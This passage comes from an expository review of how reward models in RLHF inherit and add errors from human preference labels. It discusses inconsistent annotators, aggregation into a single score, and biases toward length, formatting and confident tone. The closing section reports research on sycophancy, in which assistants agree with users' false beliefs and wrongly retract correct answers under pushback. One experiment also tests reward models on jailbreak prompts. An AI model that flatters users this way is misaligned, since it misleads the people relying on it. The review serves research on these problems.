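To find the causes of the inconsistencies, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted by hand the 44 PRISM cases in which one person had scored identical answers to the same prompt from the same model.

| Researchers' classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
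| Measurement artefact | 4 | An answer that merely repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | An answer agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

It's hard to think of a preference that would explain all three scores for the greeting. The neutral answer could seem balanced on one day and evasive on another. In the third example, the annotator probably made an ordinary mistake by failing to read the answer on one occasion.

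The classification depends heavily on judgement. The researchers called an inconsistency a non-attitude mainly when they couldn't imagine a preference about the content, so it isn't surprising that all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like fell into that category. They acknowledge that they can't observe what annotators were thinking. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, and unstable scores for greetings do little to support the paper's argument that the problem is most common in value judgements.

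Scores can also change when preferences don't. Someone might rate every answer 30 points higher in the afternoon and still prefer the same answer in every pair. The PRISM and PluriHarms figures therefore don't measure how unstable preference labels are, though the small repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggests that these labels are unstable too.

### Consistency and harm ratings

In PluriHarms, inconsistent annotators tended to rate requests as less harmful. Averaging therefore cannot be relied on to cancel their errors, as it mostly would if their ratings were too high as often as too low. When Ghafouri and colleagues divided annotators at the median level of inconsistency, the more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher on average. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests.

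The paper's abstract presents the 13 points as the effect of this filtering, but the detailed results report them as the gap between the two groups. If the groups are the same size and rated the same requests, removing the less consistent half would raise the average by only about 6.6 points.

The two groups might also differ for reasons other than unstable preferences. An annotator who gives nearly every request a score above 90 has little room to be inconsistent by 15 points, so the top of the scale could create some of the link between consistency and high scores. Removing annotators at random would also flip some close majorities. Even if consistent annotators do see more harm, they may be consistently applying a rule that is too strict. Filtering might remove noise, but it might also remove people with a more permissive view.

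Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model, and they leave open whether filtering would improve one. Their results show that label quality can depend on which annotators the developer keeps, and that inconsistent answers may bias the labels. The results don't establish how much of the preference data used to train current chatbots reflects no actual preference.

### One score for a divided population

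Even if every annotator has a firm preference, a reward model has to combine their preferences into a single score per answer. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyses this using the idea of hidden context, meaning anything that affects a label but isn't part of the reward model's input. The annotator's identity is hidden context when developers pool everyone's labels. So are the annotator's mood and interpretation of the instructions.

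In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students applying to university. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose these users make up 80% of the total and each loses 1 unit of benefit from seeing the information, while each low-income student gains 20. Including the information then adds an average of 3.2 units per user. But 80% of labels favour leaving it out, so the reward model scores the answer that includes it about 1.39 lower than the one that doesn't.

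With more than two answers, the majority doesn't necessarily win either. Suppose 51% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 49% rank them B, C, A. Everyone labels every pair according to their ranking, with no mistakes. A beats B by 51% to 49% and beats C by the same margin, so A would win a majority vote against either rival. Yet a Bradley–Terry reward model gives B the highest score:

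| Answer | Labels won against each rival | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51% against B, 51% against C | 51% | 0 |
| B | 49% against A, 100% against C | 74.5% | 0.71 |
| C | 49% against A, 0% against B | 24.5% | −0.80 |

This happens because of a condition that the best-fitting scores satisfy. For each answer a,

sum of σ(r(a) − r(c)) = sum of P(a preferred to c), taken over every other answer c

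The left side adds up the shares of comparisons that the model predicts a will win against each other answer, and the right side adds up the shares it actually wins. For A, the model predicts 33% against B and 69% against C. Both figures are wrong, but they add up to the correct total of 102%. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted total, so the answer with the highest actual total must end up with the highest score.

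Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this ranking always matches that of a Borda count, a voting rule that gives points for each position in a voter's ranking. With 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for last, the 100 voters in the example would give A 102 points, B 149 and C 49. The proof assumes unlimited labels, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a model that can give each answer any score. Real reward models learn from far fewer comparisons and must generalise across prompts, so they will follow the rule only approximately.

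### Error or compromise

The fitted score predicts that 67% of annotators prefer B to A, but only 49% do. In terms of the two proxies, this 18-point gap is a model-level error, and it would remain even if the developer collected a million more labels.

If a company can give only one answer to everybody, B is easier to defend than A. Every annotator ranks B first or second, while nearly half rank A last.

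But the rule has other consequences that a developer might not want. C is nobody's favourite, yet A would win if C were removed. In practice, the answers are whichever ones the language model happened to generate, so including a mediocre answer can change which of two better ones scores higher.

The rule also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 51% pretended to rank C above B, the totals would be 102 for A, 100 for C and 98 for B, and their favourite, A, would win. This would matter much only if annotators understood the tactic and coordinated their answers, which is unlikely among paid contractors but less unlikely among users who care about a political question.

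How strongly people feel also matters, but comparison labels don't record it. If 51% of annotators barely prefer A to B and the other 49% find A offensive, B does more good overall. If the 51% badly need A and the others hardly mind it, A does more good. The labels are identical in both situations. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average benefit from comparisons alone. In their proof, half the annotators favour an option and half oppose it. Supporters could gain 3 units of benefit while opponents lose 1, or gain 1 while opponents lose 3. The average benefit is positive in the first case and negative in the second, but the labels split 50–50 in both.

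They also give a case where B is harder to defend:

| Answer | Benefit to annotators | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60% of them, 0 for the rest | 6 |
| B | 3 for 90% of them, 1 for the rest | 2.8 |
| C | 2 for everyone | 2 |

A beats each rival on 60% of labels and has by far the highest average benefit, but B receives the highest score because it beats C on 90%. Someone could still choose B to avoid leaving 40% of people with nothing. That would be a decision about fairness, which developers who use the standard loss usually haven't made.

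### What reward models do with split labels

Many developers reduce several labels on a pair to the majority choice before training, so a three-to-one split counts the same as a unanimous vote. Zhang and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter reward models, some on majority choices and others on every individual label, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. They also trained a model to predict the 1-to-5 ratings in HelpSteer2. When it was trained on combined ratings, its average score gap on pairs where annotators had strong opposite preferences was 1.34, much closer to the 1.57 on pairs where they agreed than to the 0.86 on pairs where most called a tie.

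Training on every individual label didn't make small score gaps a reliable sign of strong disagreement. The researchers tested this with AUROC, the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen divided pair as more divided than a randomly chosen agreed one. Guessing scores 0.5. Bradley–Terry models trained on all labels scored 0.438 on MultiPref and 0.489 on HelpSteer2. In theory, the gap should shrink when people disagree, but these models had only a few labels per pair and had to predict the split for new pairs. The features that divide people, such as a large difference in length, may also produce large gaps.

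Replacing people with an AI judge doesn't avoid the problem. Zhang and colleagues tested a judge on MultiPref and found that it picked a winner on 73.1% of the pairs where people agreed and 73.8% of those where they disagreed. When people disagreed about whether a chatbot should comply with a request or refuse it, the judge favoured the answer that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A developer who trained a model on such labels would teach it to comply consistently in cases where people disagree about whether it should.

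### Scores for each annotator, or a range of scores

One reply to all of this is that researchers already know how to build richer models. An annotator-specific reward model learns separate scores for each person. A simple version is

P(annotator i picks A) = σ(kᵢ × [rᵢ(A) − rᵢ(B)])

where rᵢ is that person's own scoring of answers and kᵢ measures how reliably they choose according to it. In the example with three answers, such a model could learn that 51% of annotators rank A first and 49% rank B first, with no need to average them. Zhang and colleagues point out, however, that earlier work on personalised reward models relied on simulated disagreements, in which the researchers decided what people would disagree about and how often.

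A distributional reward model doesn't need to know who made each choice. It gives every answer a range of possible scores instead of one number. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a version that predicts a mean, μ, and a spread, s, for each answer:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, converts any number to a probability, as the logistic function does. The spread should be small for an answer that everyone finds acceptable and large for one that some people love and others hate.

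They tested this on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, where annotators judged some pairs on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. A model could guess from the prompt which standard applied, so they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. They then tested the reward models on 187 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each jailbreak came with a safe answer and a harmful one.

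| Reward model, trained on both standards | Scored the harmful answer higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, using the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, using the low end | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten score levels, using the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten score levels, using the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The low end of an answer's range is the score that only 1% of its predicted scores fall below. Harmful answers had a high mean because they were helpful, but their scores were widely spread because the standards of helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted, so judging answers by the low end penalised them. The experiment shows that a distributional model can detect a conflict nobody has labelled. However, the researchers created the conflict with artificial labels to make it harder to infer from the prompt, and they didn't train a chatbot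 on the new scores.

Zhang and colleagues tested distributional models on real disagreements. They trained the model to match all the annotators' labels on each pair, including whether they rated an answer "slightly" or "significantly" better. These grades add information because, on a single pair, the formula depends only on the ratio of the gap in means to the combined spread. A gap of 0.25 with a spread of 1 and a gap of 2.5 with a spread of 10 both predict that 60% will choose A. Graded labels can distinguish the first case, where most people find the answers similar, from the second, where people have strong, opposing preferences.

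The mean-and-spread model scored 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2 at finding divided pairs, and its accuracy on ordinary preferences was almost the same as the standard model's. A version that predicted the share of annotators giving each rating reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2. This version improves on models that did worse than guessing, but it would still rank a divided pair and an agreed pair in the wrong order about a third of the time.

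### Whether richer models can absorb all four

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that richer models could fit many of these patterns, but they object that the patterns call for different responses. A developer can't tell from a good fit which response is needed. The objection is stronger for some causes of disagreement than for others.

Richer models work best when annotators disagree because their values differ. If annotators have firm preferences and each provides enough labels, an annotator-specific model can represent those preferences faithfully. A developer can then build a chatbot that adapts to its user, or choose openly how to balance the groups. Balancing the groups still requires a rule for combining scores. Choosing that rule is a political decision, but the developer now makes it knowingly instead of leaving it to the Bradley–Terry loss without noticing.

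An annotator-specific model can reduce the effect of random mistakes by learning a low kᵢ for a careless person and giving their labels less weight. But doubling someone's kᵢ while halving all their scores leaves every prediction unchanged, so a careless annotator with strong preferences looks the same as a careful one with weak preferences unless the model assumes that people share some of their scores. Annotators may also split on a dense but correct proof because it is hard to follow, and a distributional model will then give it a large spread. If the developer favours answers that score well even at the low end of their spread, the proof loses to a simpler answer, although nobody objected to it. Neither kind of model can correct a mistake that all annotators share.

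Different readings of the question are harder still to handle, because a richer model can fit them perfectly and lead the developer to the wrong conclusion. An annotator who takes "helpful" to mean supportive will consistently choose supportive answers. In an annotator-specific model, this will look like a personal taste, because a real taste would produce the same labels. A personalised chatbot might then offer that person sympathy when they want information. To tell a different reading from a real taste, the developer has to ask annotators what they thought the question meant, or reword it and see whether they still disagree.

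Annotators with no preference cause errors mainly when each has given few labels. Suppose 1,000 annotators have no view on length and each compares ten pairs of a long and a short answer. By chance, about 109 of them will choose the same kind of answer at least eight times. A model fitted closely to these records will assign them preferences they don't have. With hundreds of labels per person, or a penalty for departing too far from the average, it would learn that their choices are close to random. An option to abstain would help, but only if developers keep it separate from a tie. Afsharrad and colleagues' general framework uses a single middle level both for annotators who find two answers about equal and for those who are unsure. Training on that label makes sense for a tie, but it gives the model false information if the annotator didn't know which answer was better.

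Constructed preferences fall somewhere in between. Ghafouri and colleagues grant that if someone chooses A in 75% of contexts, treating this as a weak preference for A can be defensible. A richer model could also take the wording of the question and the order of the answers as inputs, if the developer varied and recorded them. It could predict that an annotator will choose A under one wording and B under another, but the developer would still have to decide which wording should determine the reward.

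## What the reward model inherits and what it adds

A reward model can contain errors before anyone trains a policy against it. It may inherit errors from the annotators' labels and add others that the annotators would not make on the same pair. Experiments on length, formatting, jargon and vagueness have found signs of both inherited and added errors, although it is often hard to tell them apart.

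### How annotators' errors reach the score

The argument that annotator error enters the reward before optimisation has three premises, each of which holds under different conditions. Suppose two answers are equally accurate, but 65% of annotators choose the one that sounds more confident.

The argument assumes that training makes the model's predictions match the labels, so that it predicts a 65% chance that annotators prefer the confident answer. The model needs enough labels to estimate that rate and enough capacity to represent it. A model that can't recognise a confident tone can't learn that annotators favour it, so a weak model sometimes doesn't learn its annotators' errors.

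The argument also assumes that the labels favour the feature more than they should. If the developer wants only accuracy, annotators should choose the confident answer 50% of the time, but they choose it 65% of the time. Annotators must share the error, since random mistakes would pull the figure back towards 50%. The bias must also be present in the particular dataset used for training. Bansal and colleagues found no preference for length in their data, so a model trained on it would have had no length bias to inherit.

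Finally, a single score for each answer must be able to reproduce the labels. Under the Bradley–Terry model, predicting a 65% preference for the confident answer requires scoring it 0.62 higher, so the annotators' error becomes part of the score. If no set of scores fits all the labels, training produces a compromise, and the error on a given pair may shrink, grow or change direction.

If all three premises hold, the reward model overrates confidence as soon as its training ends, before the language model that wrote the answers is trained on the reward. The calculation uses only prompts, answers and labels.

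### From labels to the reward gap

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) extends this reasoning from one pair of answers to groups of answers. The paper studies agreement with a user's false belief, but its derivation applies to any feature that an answer either has or lacks.

Call a pair mixed if one answer has the feature and the other doesn't, and let P be the share of annotators who choose the answer with the feature. If the labels fit the Bradley–Terry model and the reward model fits the labels exactly, then on every mixed pair

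log[P/(1 − P)] = r(answer with the feature) − r(answer without it)

Now match every answer that has the feature with every answer that lacks it, and average both sides. The right side becomes the average score of answers with the feature minus the average score of answers without it. This is the reward gap, so

average of log[P/(1 − P)] on mixed pairs = reward gap

The formula weights each answer by how likely the starting language model is to write it. It leaves out pairs in which both answers have the feature or neither does, because those pairs don't compare an answer that has the feature with one that lacks it.

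If 65% of annotators choose the answer with the feature on every mixed pair, the reward gap is log(0.65/0.35), or 0.62. How much of this gap is error depends on how much the feature improves answers. If it makes them slightly better, so that careful experts would choose the answer with it 55% of the time, then 0.20 of the gap is justified and the other 0.42 is inherited error.

The average gap can be negative even when most choices favor the feature. Suppose annotators compare ten confident answers with the same cautious one. On nine pairs, 60% choose the confident answer. The tenth confident answer recommends a dangerous dose of a drug, and only 1% choose it. Confident answers win 54% of the choices overall. The gap is 0.41 on each of the first nine pairs and −4.60 on the tenth, so the average is −0.09.

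| Choices on mixed pairs | Average share for the feature | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 65% on every pair | 65% | 0.62 |
| 60% on nine pairs, 1% on one | 54.1% | −0.09 |
| The same ten pairs, after 5% of labels flip at random | 53.7% | 0.05 |

Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen even if answers with the feature win nearly all the choices, as long as annotators reject a few of them strongly enough. A negative gap therefore doesn't mean the model penalises confidence in a typical answer. In the example, the model scores nine of the ten confident answers above the cautious one.

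The last row of the table shows that label noise can turn an average penalty for confidence into an average bonus, even when the flip rate is the same on every pair. Flipping 5% of labels changes the 60% shares to 59% and the 1% share to 5.9%. Noise shrinks large score gaps more than small ones, so it weakens the one large loss far more than the nine small wins.

Real labels never fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. For this case, Shapira and colleagues prove a weaker result:

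reward gap ≥ average log-odds − e/[d(1 − d)]

Here e is the model's average error in predicting annotators' shares on mixed pairs, and all actual and predicted shares lie between d and 1 − d. Suppose the shares lie between 10% and 90% and the average log-odds is 0.62. If the predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average, the gap is at least 0.40. If they are off by 6 points, the formula subtracts 0.67, which is more than 0.62, so a positive gap is no longer guaranteed.

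The paper also gives an example in which the sign does reverse. The average log-odds is about 0.32, but the best-fitting scores have a gap of −0.07. Annotators' choices in the example run in a circle: C usually beats B, B nearly always beats D, and D nearly always beats C. A group of people who each rank the answers consistently couldn't produce a circle this strong. Each person's ranking can include at most two of those three preferences, so the three win rates can't add up to more than 200%, and in the example they add up to about 257%. Labels pooled from consistent people with different values would be much less extreme, but they also fail to fit a single set of scores, so the sign isn't guaranteed for them either.

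### A slightly wrong model of the annotator

Developers who treat Bradley–Terry scores as a measure of quality assume that only quality consistently affects people's choices. If length or tone also consistently affects those choices, the scores are an inaccurate measure of quality.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask how wrong the inferred reward can be when the assumption about human behaviour is only slightly off. They study demonstrations instead of comparisons, so the system infers what reward a person is pursuing by watching them act. To do this, it uses a model of human behaviour, usually one in which people take better actions more often. The researchers measure this model's error by the KL divergence between the behaviour it predicts and the person's real behaviour.

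The first result covers any task with continuous actions, such as choosing how far to push a lever. For any set of observed actions, and any limit on the error in the model of human behavior, however small, there is a possible person whom the model describes to within that limit in every situation but whose reward the system gets badly wrong. The squared error in the inferred reward is more than half its largest possible value.

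The proof changes the person's behaviour only at, or extremely close to, the actions in the data. Suppose the only observed action is someone pushing a lever to 0.7312, and that people with one unusual goal are enormously more likely than the model predicts to stop extremely close to that value, but otherwise behave as predicted. The range is so narrow that this barely affects their overall behaviour, so the model's error is tiny. But the observed action falls in that range, and under a correct model it would be strong evidence of the unusual goal. Hong and colleagues consider this construction unlikely in practice, because the person's behaviour would have to differ from the model's predictions at exactly the actions that were observed.

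Their second result rules out such cases by assuming that behaviour is strongly log-concave in the reward. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further never makes vanilla more popular again. Under this assumption,

average squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average error in the human model

where c measures how sharply the log-probability of a choice curves as the reward changes. Halving the error in the human model then halves the limit on the squared reward error. The assumption fails in some simple tasks, including a navigation example in the paper.

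The bound depends heavily on c. For a Bradley–Terry comparison, the curvature at a given score gap is P(1 − P), the same expression that limits the error in Shapira and colleagues' formula. It is 0.25 when annotators split evenly and about 0.01 when 99% choose the same answer. A small error in predicting choices therefore has little effect on the score gap when annotators are evenly split, but can have a large effect when they nearly all agree. Mistaking a 50% preference for 50.9% changes the gap by 0.04, while mistaking 99% for 99.9% changes it by 2.3.

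Hong and colleagues also ran experiments, in which a small modelling error never caused a large reward error. In some, simulated people crossed a grid while underestimating the chance of slipping in the wrong direction. In another, ten real people played a lunar-landing game, often crashing because they misjudged gravity. The inferred reward became steadily more accurate as the researchers changed the assumed model from a near-perfect pilot to one more like the real players. But the system had only one unknown number to infer, such as the position of the landing pad. A language reward model has billions of parameters, so these experiments are weak evidence about how it would behave.

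### A test for inherited and added error

To find out whether the annotators or the model caused an error, researchers can change one feature of an answer, then have people and the reward model each compare the two versions. If the change doesn't affect quality, each version should win 50% of the time. The table shows how to read the results.

| People choosing the version with the feature | Model's prediction | Interpretation |
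|---|---|---|
| 65% | 65% | 15 points of inherited error |
| 50% | 65% | 15 points of added error |
| 65% | 80% | 15 points of each |
| 65% | 50% | The model has avoided the annotators' error |

The test should compare the model's predicted share with people's actual share. Researchers more often count how many pairs each side wins, which can mislead. Suppose 65% of people prefer the confident version of every answer, and the reward model predicts exactly 65% each time. The model then scores the confident version higher on 100% of pairs, while a majority vote of three people picks it on only 72%. By this count the model looks far more biased than the people, even though its predictions match their preferences exactly.

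The people in the test should also resemble the annotators who labelled the training data. Otherwise, an error that the reward model seems to have added may have come from annotators with different tastes. Even if the model and the people in the test make exactly the same error, the model may have learned it from something other than its labels. To check, researchers can look for the preference behind the error in the training labels, or train a new model without the labels that contain it.

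Changing only one feature is also hard. Adding length without adding information may make an answer repetitive, and replacing plain words with technical ones may slightly change the answer's meaning. People who dislike the result may be reacting to those side effects.

### Length, structure, jargon and vagueness

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* applies this kind of test to five features: length, structure such as lists, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, the researchers used 100 questions. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add more of the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so that both versions would have any side effects of rewriting.

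The researchers tested four open reward models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters, all trained on the Skywork preference dataset. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers took the majority choice. They recruited most judges online. The questions about vagueness concerned research on language technology, so the researchers judged those pairs themselves, although they knew what they were testing.

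The reward models picked the more structured version 89.5% of the time. People picked it about as often, and disagreed with the models on only around 15% of pairs. The models therefore added little or no error about structure. They inherited an error from people only if the lists didn't make the answers better. The models also picked the more agreeable version about as often as people did.

The models picked the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people picked it only 33.7% of the time. Counting wins exaggerates the bias of a model that copies people, but that can't explain this result, because a model that copied these judges exactly would usually have picked the shorter version. The models also picked the vague version about 61% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of those pairs.

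Models and people also disagreed on more than half the pairs for jargon, but for a different reason. The models had failed to learn that people dislike needless jargon, rather than learning a strong preference for it. They picked the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, which is close to neutral, while people picked it only 20.9% of the time. If the models had chosen independently of people at those rates, the two would have disagreed on about 49% of pairs, so the models' choices predicted people's choices no better than unrelated guesses would.

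The researchers then looked for the same preferences in 2,500 pairs from the training data. When only one answer had a list structure, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. The labels leaned slightly towards jargon, although people in the test rejected it about four times out of five.

These results are compatible, because an ordinary answer with technical terms may also be more detailed or accurate, and annotators may choose it for those qualities. When a rewrite adds only jargon, people prefer the plain version. A reward model that can't separate jargon from the qualities that tend to come with it will partly reward the jargon itself. The model would be adding this error even if every label it learned from was correct.

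The difference could also come from the labels. The paper describes them as human, but the Skywork collection combines several datasets, and the people in the test did not label it. Annotators who knew more about a subject might not have minded the jargon.

Across all five features, models and people disagreed on 39.4% of pairs. Some of this disagreement is noise in the human votes. The judges' agreement ranged from 72% for length to 86% for vagueness, with a two-to-one vote counted as two thirds. Each feature had fewer than 100 pairs after the researchers removed ties and three-way splits, so small differences are unreliable, but the gaps for length and jargon are more than 25 points.

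### Why length is easy to learn

Length bias can also grow because a reward model learns length more easily than quality. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets and measured how closely each model's scores followed length across eight answers to the same prompt. WebGPT contains annotators' choices between long answers to general questions. Stack uses votes on a technical question-and-answer site. RLCD needs no annotators because a language model wrote both answers in each pair, with instructions to make one less helpful.

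| Dataset | Longer answer preferred in the data | Correlation of score with length | Correlation after balancing the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The WebGPT annotators preferred the longer answer only slightly more often than the shorter one, yet length accounts for about half the variation in the model's scores (0.72² ≈ 0.52). This correlation alone doesn't prove that the model exaggerates the annotators' preference for length. A model that had failed to learn anything about quality, and had learned only that longer answers win 55.7% of the time, would have scores that followed length perfectly, but it would still predict the correct share of wins on average.

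This seems to be much of what happened. The WebGPT model matched only 61.5% of held-out labels. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. The correlation with length disappeared, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

Length can gain influence even when a reward model doesn't exaggerate its weight, because the model may learn quality more slowly. Suppose annotators' choices depend on 1 × the difference in quality plus 0.3 × the difference in length. A reward model with limited data learns the full 0.3 for length but only 0.3 for quality, which is harder to recognise. Length now counts as much as quality in the score. The error inherited from annotators, the 0.3 weight on length, hasn't grown, but the model has learned less of the quality signal that outweighed it in their choices.

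Singhal and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tracked each training example over several rounds of training. On most pairs, the gap between the two scores stayed near zero, so the model had learned little from them. The longer answer had won in most of the pairs the model got confidently right, and the shorter answer had won in most of those it got confidently wrong.

Balancing didn't work on RLCD. The labels no longer favoured longer answers, but the scores still correlated with length at 0.62, which an imbalance in the labels can't explain. The model may have learned another feature that longer answers tend to have, such as more detail, or its reliance on length may have come from somewhere other than the balanced data. The result shows that a model can keep a length bias after the bias is removed from its labels. No annotators labelled these pairs, so it doesn't show that annotators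 would disagree with the model's choices.

### How a few hundred pairs can set a format bias

Length differs in almost every pair, so the training data contains plenty of evidence about it. Fewer answers contain formatting such as bold text, so a small number of labels can determine how a reward model scores it. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) started with pairs that GPT-4 had scored and removed all examples with the format they were studying. They then added pairs whose answers differed only in format, and labelled the formatted answer as better. They trained a reward model on the mixture and tested it on 200 new pairs that also differed only in format.

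| Biased pairs added | Model chose bold text | Model chose a list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The starting data had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.70% is around 500 pairs or fewer. The mixed-pair result explains how so few could have such an effect. The model can learn how much to reward the format only from mixed pairs, in which one answer has the format and the other doesn't. The researchers had removed all the existing mixed pairs, so the added ones were the only ones left, even though they made up less than 1% of the data. All of them favoured the format, so in theory the best-fitting reward gap would have been unlimited.

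Ordinary data contains mixed pairs with labels in both directions, so a few hundred biased ones would have less influence. The experiment is a better guide to rare features. If an emoji or a stock phrase appears in only a few hundred pairs, the habits of a handful of annotators could determine how the reward model scores it everywhere. More labels wouldn't help unless the new pairs also contained that feature.

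Zhang and colleagues also tested existing models on pairs that differed only in format. FsfairX, a standard Bradley–Terry reward model, chose bold text 95.5% of the time and lists 68.5%, but emojis only 15%. Preferred answers in its training data had more bold text and lists than rejected ones, so the researchers see the labels as the likely source of the model's preference for both. They didn't ask people to judge the same test pairs, so the results don't show how much of the preference for bold text the model added.

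### Which biases persist in newer models

Developers have known about length bias for years and have tried to remove it from their training data. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this and other biases remain in five reward models. Four are recent, including one that led a public ranking of reward models at the time. The fifth is an older model built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

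To test length, they used school mathematics problems, whose answers could be checked. They compared a wrong answer with a correct one of similar length, and then with a correct one more than twice as long. The older model was more accurate when the correct answer was long, which is the familiar bias toward length. Several of the newer models were less accurate, sometimes preferring a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Developers had curated these models' training data to remove the preference for length. The correction appears to have gone too far, producing an error that came from the developers' choices rather than the annotators'.

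All five models penalised expressions of uncertainty. The researchers added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers and left others direct. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, the models preferred the direct one, although the hedge at least signalled that the hedged one might be wrong. The models may have inherited this preference from annotators, since crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study noticed fewer mistakes in assertive answers, but the experiment didn't include human judgements of the same pairs.

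The models also favoured certain positions in a list of options. Moving the correct answer among positions A to D changed the results by 2% to 28%, depending on the model. They also still favoured answers that agreed with the user's stated view. Fein and colleagues reduced the biases about length, doubt and position with a simple adjustment inside the model, but could not reduce the bias towards agreement this way.

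These tests used questions with known answers and no human judgements, so they show that the biases persist, but not how much of each bias the models inherited.

### Errors that no annotator caused

A reward model starts preference training with what the original language model had learned, except in its new last layer. If the labels don't determine how the model should score some feature, its earlier training may determine the score instead. The argument that a reward model copies its annotators depends on having enough data and capacity to make the starting point irrelevant.

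The format experiment gives weak evidence of such an error. After the researchers removed every example with bold text, the reward model still chose bold text 57.5% of the time. This preference may have come from the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B from which they built the reward model, since it often uses bold text in its own answers. The result may also be due to chance, since a model with no preference would produce a result at least this far from 50% about 3% of the time in a test of 200 pairs. The corresponding result for lists was 51%, although the same language model often writes lists.

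Comparing reward models that share their preference training but start from different language models provides another kind of evidence. Three of the models that Fein and colleagues tested come from the same Skywork training process. They labelled answers with "low", "medium" or "high" confidence and recorded which label each reward model scored highest. They then measured the correlation between that label and whether the model could pick out the correct answer, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

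| Starting language model | Correlation of preferred confidence with correctness |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.07 |

The two larger models have about the same number of parameters, but one scores nearly twice as high. If both learned from the same labels, the labels are unlikely to explain the difference. The starting model is a plausible cause, but each row describes only one training run, and repeating a run with the examples in a different random order might also change the result.

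Reward models may also favour text that resembles the output of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each of 4,800 answers was of each of ten language models, relative to the others. The correlations with reward averaged only about 0.1, but some reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction, corresponding to 4% to 16% of the variation in how a reward model ranks answers. They suspect that reward models learn these styles from preference data, much of which contains answers by the same families of models. They cite a 2026 study by Malik and colleagues, which found that reward models rank answers from their own base model's family slightly higher. Either pretraining or preference data in which that family's answers often won could explain this result.

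To separate these explanations, researchers could train reward models from several language models on the same labels, and repeat each run with the data in different random orders. If the reward models built from one language model consistently made an error that the others didn't, labels and chance could not explain the difference. The researchers could then ask the original annotators to judge the pairs on which the models disagreed, to find out which models had added the error.

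## Sycophancy and the dispute over its source

Sycophancy is agreeing with a user's stated or implied belief even when it is false. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. The developers had trained all five assistants on human feedback, and the paper traced part of the problem to annotators who prefer answers that agree with the user. Many later papers repeated this explanation, often in a stronger form. Two papers from 2026 dispute how much of the sycophancy it explains.

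Sycophancy is a hard case because agreeing with the user is often correct. An annotator who picks the more agreeable of two answers may be rewarding accuracy, if the user was right, or respect for the user's wishes, if the question was a matter of taste. We therefore can't tell how often annotators make a mistake by counting how often they prefer agreement.

### What has to be shown at each stage

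To measure error in the labels, researchers need pairs of answers to a user who is wrong, where one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. The annotators' error is the gap between their choices and those of careful checkers. Researchers also need the reward model's scores for the same pairs, to separate the error it inherited from the error it added. To test the effect on the trained policy, they need to compare two training runs that differ only in whether the reward contains the error. A chatbot's sycophancy alone doesn't show that preference training caused it, because the model may have learned to agree with users before that training.

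The labels can contain a large error even if training on them makes a model less sycophantic. Suppose that on each such pair, 30% of annotators choose the agreeing answer, while only 2% of careful checkers would. The annotators' error is 28 percentage points, but a reward model trained on their labels still scores the agreeing answer 0.85 lower than the correction. Training on the careful checkers' labels would have put it 3.89 lower. The annotators' errors in this example weaken the penalty for agreeing, but they don't teach the policy to agree, because that would require a higher average reward for answers that agree.

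### Agreement in Anthropic's helpfulness labels

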